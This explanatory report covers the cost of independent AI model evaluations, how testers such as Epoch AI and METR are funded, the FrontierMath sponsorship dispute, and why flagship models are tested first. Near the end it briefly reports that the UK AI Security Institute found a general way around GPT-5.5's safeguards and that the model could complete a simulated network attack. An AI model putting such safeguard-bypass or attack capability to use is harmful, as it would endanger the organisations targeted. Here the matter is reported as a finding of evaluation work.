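Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark because of its cost. They later stopped adding models to their leaderboard, but Hugging Face reported in April 2026 that they did so to focus on reliability. By then the leaderboard had grown from 21,730 agent runs to 26,597. At the original study's average of $1.84 per run, the extra runs would have cost about $9,000.

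The team had found problems that testing more models wouldn't solve. On CORE-Bench and AssistantBench, the test environment had errors in roughly 40% of runs. An agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. A follow-up paper by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures of reliability and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly.

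Hugging Face links the pause to money by noting that reducing noise requires more runs, but it doesn't report that the team ran out of funds. Even with enough money, the researchers would have had to choose between adding models to a test they no longer fully trusted and spending their time improving it. Whatever the reason for the pause, models released during it don't appear alongside the earlier ones.

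Other researchers have kept their bills down by running only a few models. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines existing public results from 24 benchmarks with new runs on six others, which include legal, clinical and scientific work. The researchers ran the same five models on each of the six, with the same scaffold, for about $10,000 in total. That averages $333 per model per benchmark, so a sixth model at a typical price would have added about $2,000. If each model attempted all 1,970 tasks once, each attempt cost about a dollar, and eight attempts per task would have cost about $80,000 in total.

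Krsteski and colleagues, who were trying to fill gaps in the public data, write that these data are uneven because "running trials is expensive at frontier-model scale" and because several recent projects release only total scores. They are describing the field, and they don't name any model that they dropped from their own runs.

Cost is also a poor guide to which benchmarks have the widest coverage in their collection. The collection has results for 192 systems (each a combination of a model and a scaffold) on SWE-bench Verified, 146 on TerminalBench (a set of command-line tasks), and 108 on a test in which models choose and call software functions. It has 16 on GDPval (a benchmark of professional work), seven on τ²-bench, and five on each of the six benchmarks that Krsteski and colleagues ran themselves. SWE-bench Verified has the most results even though one pass with a flagship model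 costs hundreds of dollars. Its fame and its value in product announcements probably explain this better than its price does. The counts include only results published in enough detail for Krsteski and colleagues to use, so they miss unpublished tests.

Some groups set a spending limit in the benchmark itself. ResearchGym, which asks agents to do machine-learning research, allows $10 of API use and 12 to 24 hours on one graphics processor per task. Hugging Face estimates that running all five tasks with three repeats costs $540 to $1,260, which many university groups can afford. But $10 buys at most 400,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 5, and fewer once input tokens are counted, so a flagship model could score lower than it would with a larger budget.

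Expert grading can also limit the number of models tested. In the second round of First Proof, a test built on unpublished mathematical results, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty experts judged the 39 submissions, with two or three on each. That is roughly 20 to 30 reviews per system, so a fifth system would need about that many more, however cheap its tokens were. The Erdős benchmark avoids this work by accepting only proofs that software can check, but it gives no partial credit for flawed or unfinished arguments, as a human referee can.

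### Public leaderboards

ARC Prize limits the cost of the whole ARC-AGI-3 evaluation to $10,000 and leaves any system that reaches the limit off the leaderboard. Epoch's Erdős benchmark has a $300 limit for each attempt. An attempt that reaches it counts as a failure, but the model stays in the results.

ARC Prize's $10,000 limit would have excluded the most expensive past results. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that o3 cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, so $10,000 would cover only three puzzles. Epoch's index uses scores from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so any system that ARC Prize excluded from those leaderboards would also lack those scores in Epoch's data, unless Epoch found them elsewhere.

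Artificial Analysis lists cheap and expensive models together and publishes the cost next to the score. A full run of Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, so the model would have stayed on the list under a $10,000 limit like ARC Prize's, but only by $60. Readers who care about cost can exclude expensive models themselves, and others can still see the best available score. However, Artificial Analysis has to pay to run the expensive models, and each time it makes the index harder, it has to decide which older models to run again.

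Testers can also drop a benchmark because it no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) covers 86 models, but the firm no longer runs the test on new releases. Seven models had reached 95% or better, and Claude Opus 5 led with 97%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.6 percentage points behind, a gap of three bugs that a second run could reverse. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors, and it now labels the test "Flawed". Testing another flagship model would cost several hundred dollars and do little to show which model is better, so a new model can be missing from Vals AI's table even if the firm could easily afford to run it.

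## Who pays for the testing

In July 2026, two months before it released its benchmark of Erdős problems, Epoch AI received $600,000 for a "compute budget" from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. At the benchmark's limit of $300 per problem, the grant would pay for 29 full runs. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists no other grant for computing alone. Testers otherwise buy tokens with general grants and contract income, or use tokens that developers give them free. The developers that donate tokens and sign contracts often make the models that the testers measure.

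### Grants

Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch go back to 2022.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
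| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch can also spend general support on tokens, so the $600,000 may be only part of what it pays to run models. It gets most of its money from donors rather than AI companies, but it depends heavily on one donor.

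METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding group housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institution RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a further recommendation of $548,000 for METR from the investor Jaan Tallinn, including a $428,000 matching pledge that Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. METR also names Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute as supporters, without giving amounts.

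METR seems to need most of this money to pay staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the main constraint on publishing more and better research was hiring excellent researchers and engineers. Fundraising limited hiring to some degree, because METR was competing with AI companies whose pay was "skyrocketing". Testers' shortages of staff and money are therefore partly the same problem. Free tokens from a developer relieve the smaller part of it, because METR can't use them to pay salaries.

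Funders also pay to build benchmarks. *Grant*, a record on the aggregator Longterm Wiki, shows that Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 in March 2024 to develop a benchmark of web-based tasks in software work. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists much smaller grants to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, including $37,000 to improve benchmarks. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) records a much larger sum, $10 million for RAND in September 2025.

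A grant to build a benchmark usually pays for a test once, but running the test costs money again for every new model. At the median price on the Princeton leaderboard, a pass over Online Mind2Web costs $276, so testing 20 models a year would cost about $5,500, which is small next to the Carnegie Mellon grant. Flagship models can each cost more than $1,500 on the same test, so testing 20 of them would cost at least $30,000, and whoever maintains the leaderboard would have to raise that money every year.

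### Tokens that developers give away

METR doesn't put a value on the free tokens it receives, which it calls "significant," but a theft gave some idea of the scale. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR free. Epoch's compute grant was worth the same amount.

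METR said it was used to large volumes of tokens and unexplained API errors, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding rate limits. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it had no natural ceiling on spending, and it could not set a limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

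The theft shows how much usage the allowance could cover, which may be far more than METR itself uses. At the example prices used earlier, $600,000 would pay for 109 full evaluations with caching or 18 without it, and METR added 14 entries to its time-horizon log in 2025. METR clearly had enough tokens, at least for this developer's public models.

Free access also includes things that testers can't buy without an agreement with the developer, however much money they have. Some of METR's keys, for example, give access to models before release, models without their usual safeguards, or the reasoning that providers hide from ordinary customers.

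Epoch also received free API credits from OpenAI for its 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath. Its list of funders covers money but not such credits, so readers can't work out what share of its testing the credits support.

### Credit programmes for researchers

University groups and smaller nonprofits can apply for free API credits, but the amounts are much smaller than METR's allowance.

| Developer | Who can apply | Award | Applications reviewed |
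|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority | $1,000, more in rare cases | Monthly |
| OpenAI | Researchers at academic and research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Quarterly |
| Google | Academic researchers, including PhD students | No stated amount | Monthly |

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says the company sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and can't reply to those it rejects. OpenAI says it is especially interested in researchers with little money. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists evaluations and benchmarks first among its areas of interest and offers higher rate limits, which help testers who must launch hundreds of runs at once.

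A $1,000 award is enough to run some agent benchmarks but far too little for others. Every model in this table comes from a company that offers such an award.

| One pass | Cost | What $1,000 covers |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA with GPT-5.5 | $122 | 8 passes |
| SWE-bench Verified with Claude 5 | $715 | 1 pass |
| SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5 | $760 | 1 pass |
| GAIA with Claude 5 | $1,305 | 77% of a pass |
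| PaperBench with o1 | about $9,500 | about a tenth of a pass |
| FrontierMath Erdős with GPT-5.5 | up to $20,400 | about a twentieth of a pass |

One award therefore buys a single score for a flagship model on a popular coding benchmark. The nine passes needed to detect a two-point improvement would take seven awards for GPT-5.5 alone, and the study by Krsteski and colleagues would have taken ten. Each company's credits work only on its own models, so a group comparing models from three developers has to apply to all three and may hear back from only one.

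The timing of credits can be as much of an obstacle as the amount. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, credits usually arrive four to six weeks after each quarterly review. A researcher who applies in early July, just after the June review, might start testing in late October or November. The credits would still work on the public models OpenAI offered by then, but a group that wanted to test a new release in its first weeks would have to pay. A researcher whose credits run out halfway through a benchmark has to apply again.

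Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exempts award holders from its usage policy. Anthropic warns that its enforcement team will act as usual against accounts whose prompts break the rules too often, even when the prompts are meant to make a model misbehave for research. This is unlikely to affect a tester who measures how well a model solves mathematics problems, but one who measures whether it will help with a cyberattack could lose the account partway through.

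Developers also run larger programmes for scientists generally. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a $250 million initiative that includes free access to ChatGPT's advanced features. Access was initially open to 10,000 users at a limited number of universities. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or cheaper Claude subscriptions for a year, in addition to its existing credits for high-impact scientific projects. Anthropic alone decides who receives those credits.

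Chat subscriptions help independent testing very little, because they suit a person typing questions, while a benchmark needs software to send thousands of requests and record the answers. Epoch staff have tested a few models by hand on chat websites, but doing the same for the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, each of which takes dozens of steps, would be impractical.

### Commissions and the FrontierMath dispute

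Some developers pay testers for specific projects. Epoch's list of work for partners includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, a small pilot for a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024, and several projects for OpenAI. The list omits prices and may omit engagements under $30,000. Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its partners, and puts any profit back into its work, mainly its public research. Fees from developers can therefore help pay for tests of their competitors. But when a company commissions an evaluation of its own model, it chooses what gets tested.

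The best-known commissioned benchmark is FrontierMath. Epoch needed money to pay mathematicians to write a set of very hard, unpublished problems. The technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several possible funders for the full version before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI paid for 300 problems, which it owns, and supplied technical expertise.

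Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. Their agreement required OpenAI's permission before any public disclosure. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Epoch then updated its paper to name OpenAI as a partner, but still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see nearly all the solutions.

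OpenAI had meanwhile reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems. The timing made the arrangement look worse, because OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that an AI company had funded the project. The agreement didn't prevent Epoch from telling them, and Epoch admitted that its communication with contributors should have been "more systematic and transparent".

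In January 2025, Epoch published the full terms, under which it could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but couldn't share questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch said it was finishing a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions.

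If OpenAI had trained on the answers it owns, its models should do better on the other 250 problems than on the 50 held-out ones. But this check can detect only a large effect. For a model that solves 30% of problems in a single run, the standard error is 6.5 points on the 50 problems, 2.9 on the 250, and 7.1 on the difference between the two scores. The gap would have to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, so a leak that added five points could easily go unnoticed. The comparison is also valid only if the two sets are equally hard.

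The arrangement gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, and readers learned of it only after they had seen the scores, but none of this shows that OpenAI misused its access. The arrangement may also have affected which models Epoch could test. Testing a model means sending the problems to whoever hosts it, so Epoch had to be careful about hosts, as it was with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose these arrangements publicly. It kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems for FrontierMath. Its list of partnerships for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and a verifier for the benchmark of unsolved problems.

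Artificial Analysis makes its money by selling subscriptions to companies choosing between models and by doing private benchmarking for AI companies, its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, told the podcast Latent Space in January 2026. They said nobody could pay for a place on the public site. They also described a "mystery shopper" policy, in which staff open accounts that developers can't trace to the firm and run the same tests through them. If a developer gave the firm's known account a better version of its model, the scores from the two accounts should differ. A tester who relies on donated tokens can't easily do this, because the donor knows which account has the credits.

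### Whether free tokens change what gets tested

A tester with a fixed budget has a reason to favour a donor's model, even if the donor doesn't ask for it. A group with $3,000 can test four flagship models once each if each pass costs $750. If one developer supplies free tokens, the group can still test four other models and also run that developer's model six or eight times.

Extra runs paid for with free credits can make a comparison uneven even when every model is on the chart. They narrow the margin of error for the model that gets them, and they raise any score that counts a problem as solved if the model solves it once. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 had 32 runs and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had one. Credits don't fully explain that difference, because Epoch's staff had to run Deep Think by hand.

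METR's records are a better test of whether free tokens affect which models get tested. METR labels each report as either a partnership with a company or as having no company involvement. Of 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, 12 were partnerships, including every report on a closed model. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

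Free tokens could explain this pattern by determining which models get tested, but there are other good explanations. METR wants to measure the most capable models, and the companies that make them are also its partners. Publishing a report alongside a new model usually requires access before release, which only the developer can give.

The time-horizon log fits the token explanation less well. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 15 of its 22 entries. Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have also given METR access and tokens, but they account for three entries in total. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI account for the other four, and METR doesn't name any of them as a donor. The three models that METR listed as missing a time horizon all came from companies that had given it tokens, so free tokens were not enough to get a model measured.

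A stronger test would need records that testers rarely publish, such as who paid for each evaluation, how many tokens it used, and which models the tester considered but left out. Researchers could then check whether models without outside funding for their evaluations wait longer or get fewer runs. Without those records, the effect on coverage is plausible but unmeasured.

Developers can also withdraw what they give. Google says that it grants and removes credits at its discretion. There seems to be no public case of a developer cutting off a tester because of an unwelcome result, but there would also be no public sign if a tester avoided such results to keep its access. Barnes listed free model access among METR's "conflicting incentives". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected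 the design of the pilot. For example, participants could leave it silently. This is direct evidence of influence on how METR assesses companies, but not on which models it chooses for a public chart.

To guard against conflicts of interest, METR takes no payment for evaluations or risk assessments, and it says it discloses any conflict it can't remove in the report concerned. Barnes wrote in her post that METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes also sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce real or apparent conflicts. For the 2026 risk report, METR sent companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, without asking for their approval.

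Epoch requires full editorial control over work that it can publish. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, and argues that if AI progresses rapidly, gains on those shares would give it more money when its work matters most. These investments give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, though a diversified portfolio would gain very little from one company's score on one benchmark.

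Some testers could do without free tokens more easily than others. If METR had paid for the 14 entries it made in 2025 at the example prices, the runs would have cost between $77,000 and $468,000, assuming every run reached the token limit. METR could probably have afforded that, with $17 million from the Audacious Project alone. It would have had more difficulty paying for elicitation and the rest of its research, which also use free tokens. A university group whose whole study costs $10,000 has much more to lose by turning down credits.

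Testers who pay still depend on the developer, which can close their accounts and decide whether to share unreleased models and hidden reasoning. The better argument for free access is that without it, these models would usually get no outside test. That argument depends on disclosure, because readers can only take the free tokens into account if they know the developer supplied them. This is why the late disclosure of FrontierMath's sponsor did more damage than the sponsorship itself.

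### Public money and rules that make developers pay

Governments pay for some testing. The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It tests models itself and also funds METR. The European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR for technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks, though METR says this contract is a small part of its income.

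Public bodies also rely on donors. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money from entrepreneurs, reports a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests models' ability to manipulate people. Apart is doing the work for the European AI Office, whose enforcement powers take effect in August. Another grant pays for manipulation evaluations that the research group FAR.AI is developing for the Office's consortium.

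The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, moves some of the cost to developers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable released models to monitor serious risks. This includes access to the models' reasoning, where available, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission and not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly.

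Free access under the code would remove the token bill for some testers and make their access harder to withdraw. But the code is voluntary and doesn't specify how much access is "adequate", and companies publish their own criteria for choosing evaluators. A tester could do far more with a free allowance of $600,000 than with one of $1,000. The provision is also for work on systemic risk, such as whether a model could help with a large cyberattack, so a group that wants to know which model repairs software best would probably still have to pay.

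A tester that gets free access to a model still has to pay its staff. METR has a rule against accepting compensation for risk assessments, so its donors would have paid for its researchers' time during the 11-week investigation at Anthropic.

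## Why flagship models are tested first

The best-known testers start with flagship models, even though these cost the most to run. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main companies, and all eight entries that METR added to its time-horizon log in early 2026 are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testers do this mainly because much of the work of testing a model costs the same whatever its token price, and because readers are most interested in the newest top result.

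### Work that costs the same for every model

Staff time for set-up, elicitation and review doesn't fall when a developer charges less per token. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old ones. One reason was that some, such as OpenAI's early models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools. GPT-2 is small enough to run on a laptop, so the price of running it can hardly have mattered.

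Skipping this work can make a cheap test nearly worthless. Three older open-weight models, Yi-34B-Chat and two from Mistral, averaged 13% to 15% in Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%. The models often didn't answer in the required format, and Epoch gives no points for such answers. The runs cost very little, but the scores reflect formatting more than knowledge of science, and separating the two would take staff time.

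Suppose a flagship evaluation uses $7,000 of tokens, a mid-price one uses $1,400, and each takes one person 60 hours. At $150 an hour, staff time costs $9,000 for each evaluation. The flagship's tokens cost five times as much, but its total cost of $16,000 is only about one and a half times the other's $10,400. If the developers donate the tokens, each evaluation costs the tester $9,000.

### Four flagships or sixteen smaller models

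Suppose a grant pays the staff and the tester has $30,000 per quarter for tokens. The table shows two ways to spend it and repeats the second with a limit of five evaluations per quarter.

| Choice | Flagship models | Mid-price models | Total evaluations | Token bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly flagships | 4 | 1 | 5 | $29,400 |
| Mostly mid-price models | 1 | 16 | 17 | $29,400 |
| Mostly mid-price models, at most five evaluations | 1 | 4 | 5 | $12,600 |

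If money is the only limit, the tester can afford either of the first two choices, and the second covers more than three times as many models. With the staff limit, the second is no longer possible. The closest the tester can get is one flagship and four mid-price models, which leaves $17,400 unspent. The staff can't run another evaluation that quarter, so the tester might as well spend the money on testing flagships instead of mid-price models.

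Testing one flagship model costs as much as testing five mid-price models. If money is the only limit, mid-price models are the better purchase when each result is more than a fifth as useful as a flagship result. If staff time limits testers to five models, a mid-price result has to be as useful as a flagship result to justify testing that model instead.

Five evaluations per quarter is close to METR's actual pace of about four to six new log entries. Its staff also have other work, such as the 11-week investigation at Anthropic.

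The preference for flagships is strongest where each model needs elicitation and human review, and weaker where testing is mostly automatic. Artificial Analysis ran more than 80 models without reasoning for about $2,400, so it had little reason to leave out cheap ones. The Princeton group already had its benchmark and scaffolds running when it dropped Claude Opus 4.1 from Online Mind2Web and kept the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.

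### Demand for the newest result

METR's chart has an audience well outside research. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a February 2026 news report, says the tech world seems to hang on each update to it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls it the most famous chart in AI. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical LessWrong post from December 2025, suggests that the chart has influenced large investment decisions, though the evidence is anecdotal.

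A new leading model can move the chart a long way with a small gain in accuracy. One commenter on that post put the scores on METR's tasks at about 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their time horizons on the task suite METR used at the time were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so a gain of five percentage points from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 doubled the time horizon. A METR staff member, replying in a personal capacity, explained that the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in raw score become exponential gains in time horizon.

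METR left some weaker models out of its re-estimates, partly because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the estimated trend. Of the 33 models tested on the old tasks, 17 had been state of the art, compared with 11 of the 14 tested on the new tasks.

METR's log includes several models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that were not expected to lead, which contradicts the LessWrong post's stronger claim that METR adds a model only when it expects the model to push the frontier. The log also includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which METR evaluated in 2025 when OpenAI was assessing the model's risks. METR published a summary of its advice on that assessment. A specific question about risk can therefore lead METR to test a weaker model.

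There is less direct evidence that funders prefer flagships. Most of Epoch's grants are for general support, which leaves the choice of models to Epoch. The EU's code of practice does favour flagships, because its commitment to free access for outside evaluators covers a company's most capable released models.

### Paying early for a warning

The best argument for testing flagships first is that it gives other people time to prepare. In the short talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) bases this argument on two trends. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when users spend more on running them, and the price of reaching any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year in the data he cites. A capability that is expensive when it first appears is therefore likely to become cheap, and many more people will then be able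 to use it. Cottier estimates that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and on time would cost perhaps millions of dollars per year. Without that spending, he argues, large effects in the near future may be hard to foresee.

The length of the warning depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose a model first completes a task for $300, the limit per problem on Epoch's Erdős benchmark. The cost would fall to $3 in about two years at Cottier's slowest rate and in about eight months at his fastest. It would take almost three years at the MIT group's estimate for GPQA Diamond, which has prices falling by a factor of 5.3 per year.

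The argument is weaker for long agent tasks. Cottier's example is the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, and he says it is unclear whether prices will keep falling so fast. The MIT group's estimate for SWE-bench Verified was so uncertain that the price may not have fallen. If the price of a long agent task falls slowly, an early test gives a longer but less urgent warning.

Cottier's argument works only if testers also spend heavily on each flagship, since a low-cost run won't reveal capabilities that appear only at high cost. With a limit of $100 per problem, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero on the Erdős benchmark about two times in three, leaving readers unaware that it could solve any of the conjectures.

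Millions of dollars per year is a lot for a nonprofit but modest compared with what AI companies use themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 of coding agents per day in October 2026 at customer prices, up 62% from September. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, the same as Epoch's whole compute grant. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 per day. The hypothetical tester's $30,000 for the quarter would cover 12 and a half days of usage by the median researcher, or just over one day by the researcher at the 90th percentile. OpenAI presumably pays less than list prices, but the comparison suggests that outside testers may not be spending enough to see what the models do for their heaviest users.

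Testing a flagship model can also stand in for testing smaller ones. If a developer's best model fails at a task after a thorough attempt, its smaller models would probably fail too. This inference is less reliable between companies. For example, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved two FrontierMath problems that no other model solved. A flagship's success also doesn't show whether a smaller model could do the same.

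### What goes unmeasured

Because testers evaluate flagship models first, smaller models, lower effort settings, later versions and less prominent developers often have no independent result. The table compares the models in METR's time-horizon log as of August 2026 with those Epoch AI ran on its Erdős benchmark for the September release.

| Model | METR time-horizon log, August 2026 | Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, September 2026 |
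|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | added April 10 | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | added April 15 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | added May 8 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none; METR notes the gap | no |
| Grok 4.3 | none; METR notes the gap | no |
| GPT-5.5 | none; METR notes the gap | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 | none | no |
| Claude Opus 5 | none | no |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | yes |
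| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | not yet released | yes |

No model in the table has both results. Timing explains much of this, because METR added nothing to its log after May 8 and Epoch's benchmark came out four months later. The table also understates what the two organisations have tested, since Epoch has run other benchmarks on some of these models and METR has measured some models that never appeared in its log. METR's November update may have filled some of the gaps in the middle column.

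According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizons on Epoch's site come directly from METR, so the site has none for models that METR skips.

DeepSeek V4 is the only open-weight model in the table, and it has neither result. Open-weight models are among the most widely usable, partly because their developers can't withdraw them after release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that V4 is three to six months behind the leading models. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, so if DeepSeek is right, V4's would be between a quarter and half of the leaders'. This estimate for V4 relies on DeepSeek's account of its own model, which independent testing is supposed to replace.

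Cottier's argument has the same weakness. An early test of a flagship gives useful warning only if people know roughly how long cheaper models take to catch up, and they can't learn that without testing some of the cheaper models too.

A small experiment by the technology site VentureBeat suggests that testing models can cost little. According to Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, a Romanian news report, VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a real program of about 8,400 lines. It gave each of four models three attempts at each bug, with up to 70 tool calls per attempt.

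| Model | Attempts passed, out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per passed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

The three cheaper models together cost less than half as much as Fable 5.2. All four models fixed the simplest bug on every attempt, so a buyer with only simple bugs could save almost all the money by using DeepSeek. Testing Fable 5.2 alone would not have shown this. Fifteen attempts are too few to distinguish the two Anthropic models. In a second round with up to 100 tool calls, Opus 5.5 also passed 10, for about $33.

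The experiment also used a version of Fable that was not available in September. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, and had released Fable 5.2 by November. Testers who need weeks for each model could spend all their time on one company's updates, and an older score may no longer describe the model that customers are using.

### What the gaps do to comparisons

Testers choose models for reasons closely related to how good the models are, so the untested ones are not a random sample. METR's trend line describes how quickly the best public models are improving, but not how quickly typical models or the cheapest models that can do a given job are improving.

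The LessWrong post suggests that this selection, combined with METR's curve-fitting, makes steady exponential growth almost certain to appear. The METR staff member replied that other curves also give an exponential trend. Choosing only likely record holders could hide a slowdown for a while, because a run of disappointing models would leave no points on the chart. But the next record would then come later, and the longer wait would flatten the fitted line and reveal the slowdown.

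Picking the highest result at each date also biases the results slightly upward, because the top model is more likely to have been lucky. Suppose several models have the same true time horizon, and the 95% interval of each measurement runs from half the estimate to double it. If the errors are independent, the highest of two estimates will typically be about 20% too high, and the highest of four about 45% too high. The real bias should be smaller because METR gives every model the same tasks, so they share much of the error. If the number of models close to the top stays the same over time, the bias raises the whole trend line without making it steeper.

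Repeating tests only on selected models can also distort comparisons. On METR's old tasks, Grok 4's time horizon was 109 minutes, 79% as long as GPT-5's 138 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose to 214 minutes on METR's new tasks, but Grok 4 was not among the 14 models METR re-estimated. In a comparison of the latest available estimates, Grok 4's time horizon is therefore only 51% as long as GPT-5's. Grok 4's estimate would probably have risen as well, since o3's rose by 29%.

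Even testing every public model would miss those that companies keep for their own use. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. When METR included unreleased models, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress with no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The two estimates are weaker evidence, because 1.7 is well inside METR's interval.

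Some readers estimate results for models that METR hasn't tested. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb based on Epoch's capabilities index, which covers far more models than METR does. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, doubled with every five points on the index. By this rule, an untested model ten points above a tested one would have a time horizon four times as long.

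The rule is based mostly on flagship models, so it may not hold for a small model or one from a less prominent developer. For example, it would overestimate a model that is good at exam questions but poor at long agent tasks. Naam instead objects that such estimates are much longer than the real tasks models complete 80% of the time in data from inside OpenAI and Google. Those tasks last about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, while the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This gap mainly reflects the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and ordinary work, so it would probably remain large even if METR had tested every model directly.

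Readers also can't infer anything about a model's safety or capability from a missing result. GPT-5.5 had no time horizon in METR's log, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

A time horizon would not have established whether GPT-5.5 was safe either, because it measures what a model can do, not whether its safeguards work. The institute's experts found a general way around OpenAI's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify this on the final version.

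### Which gaps testers explain

Testers have given cost as the reason for only some of these gaps.

| Missing result | Tester's explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 on the Princeton group's web benchmark | Expected cost of about $20,000 |
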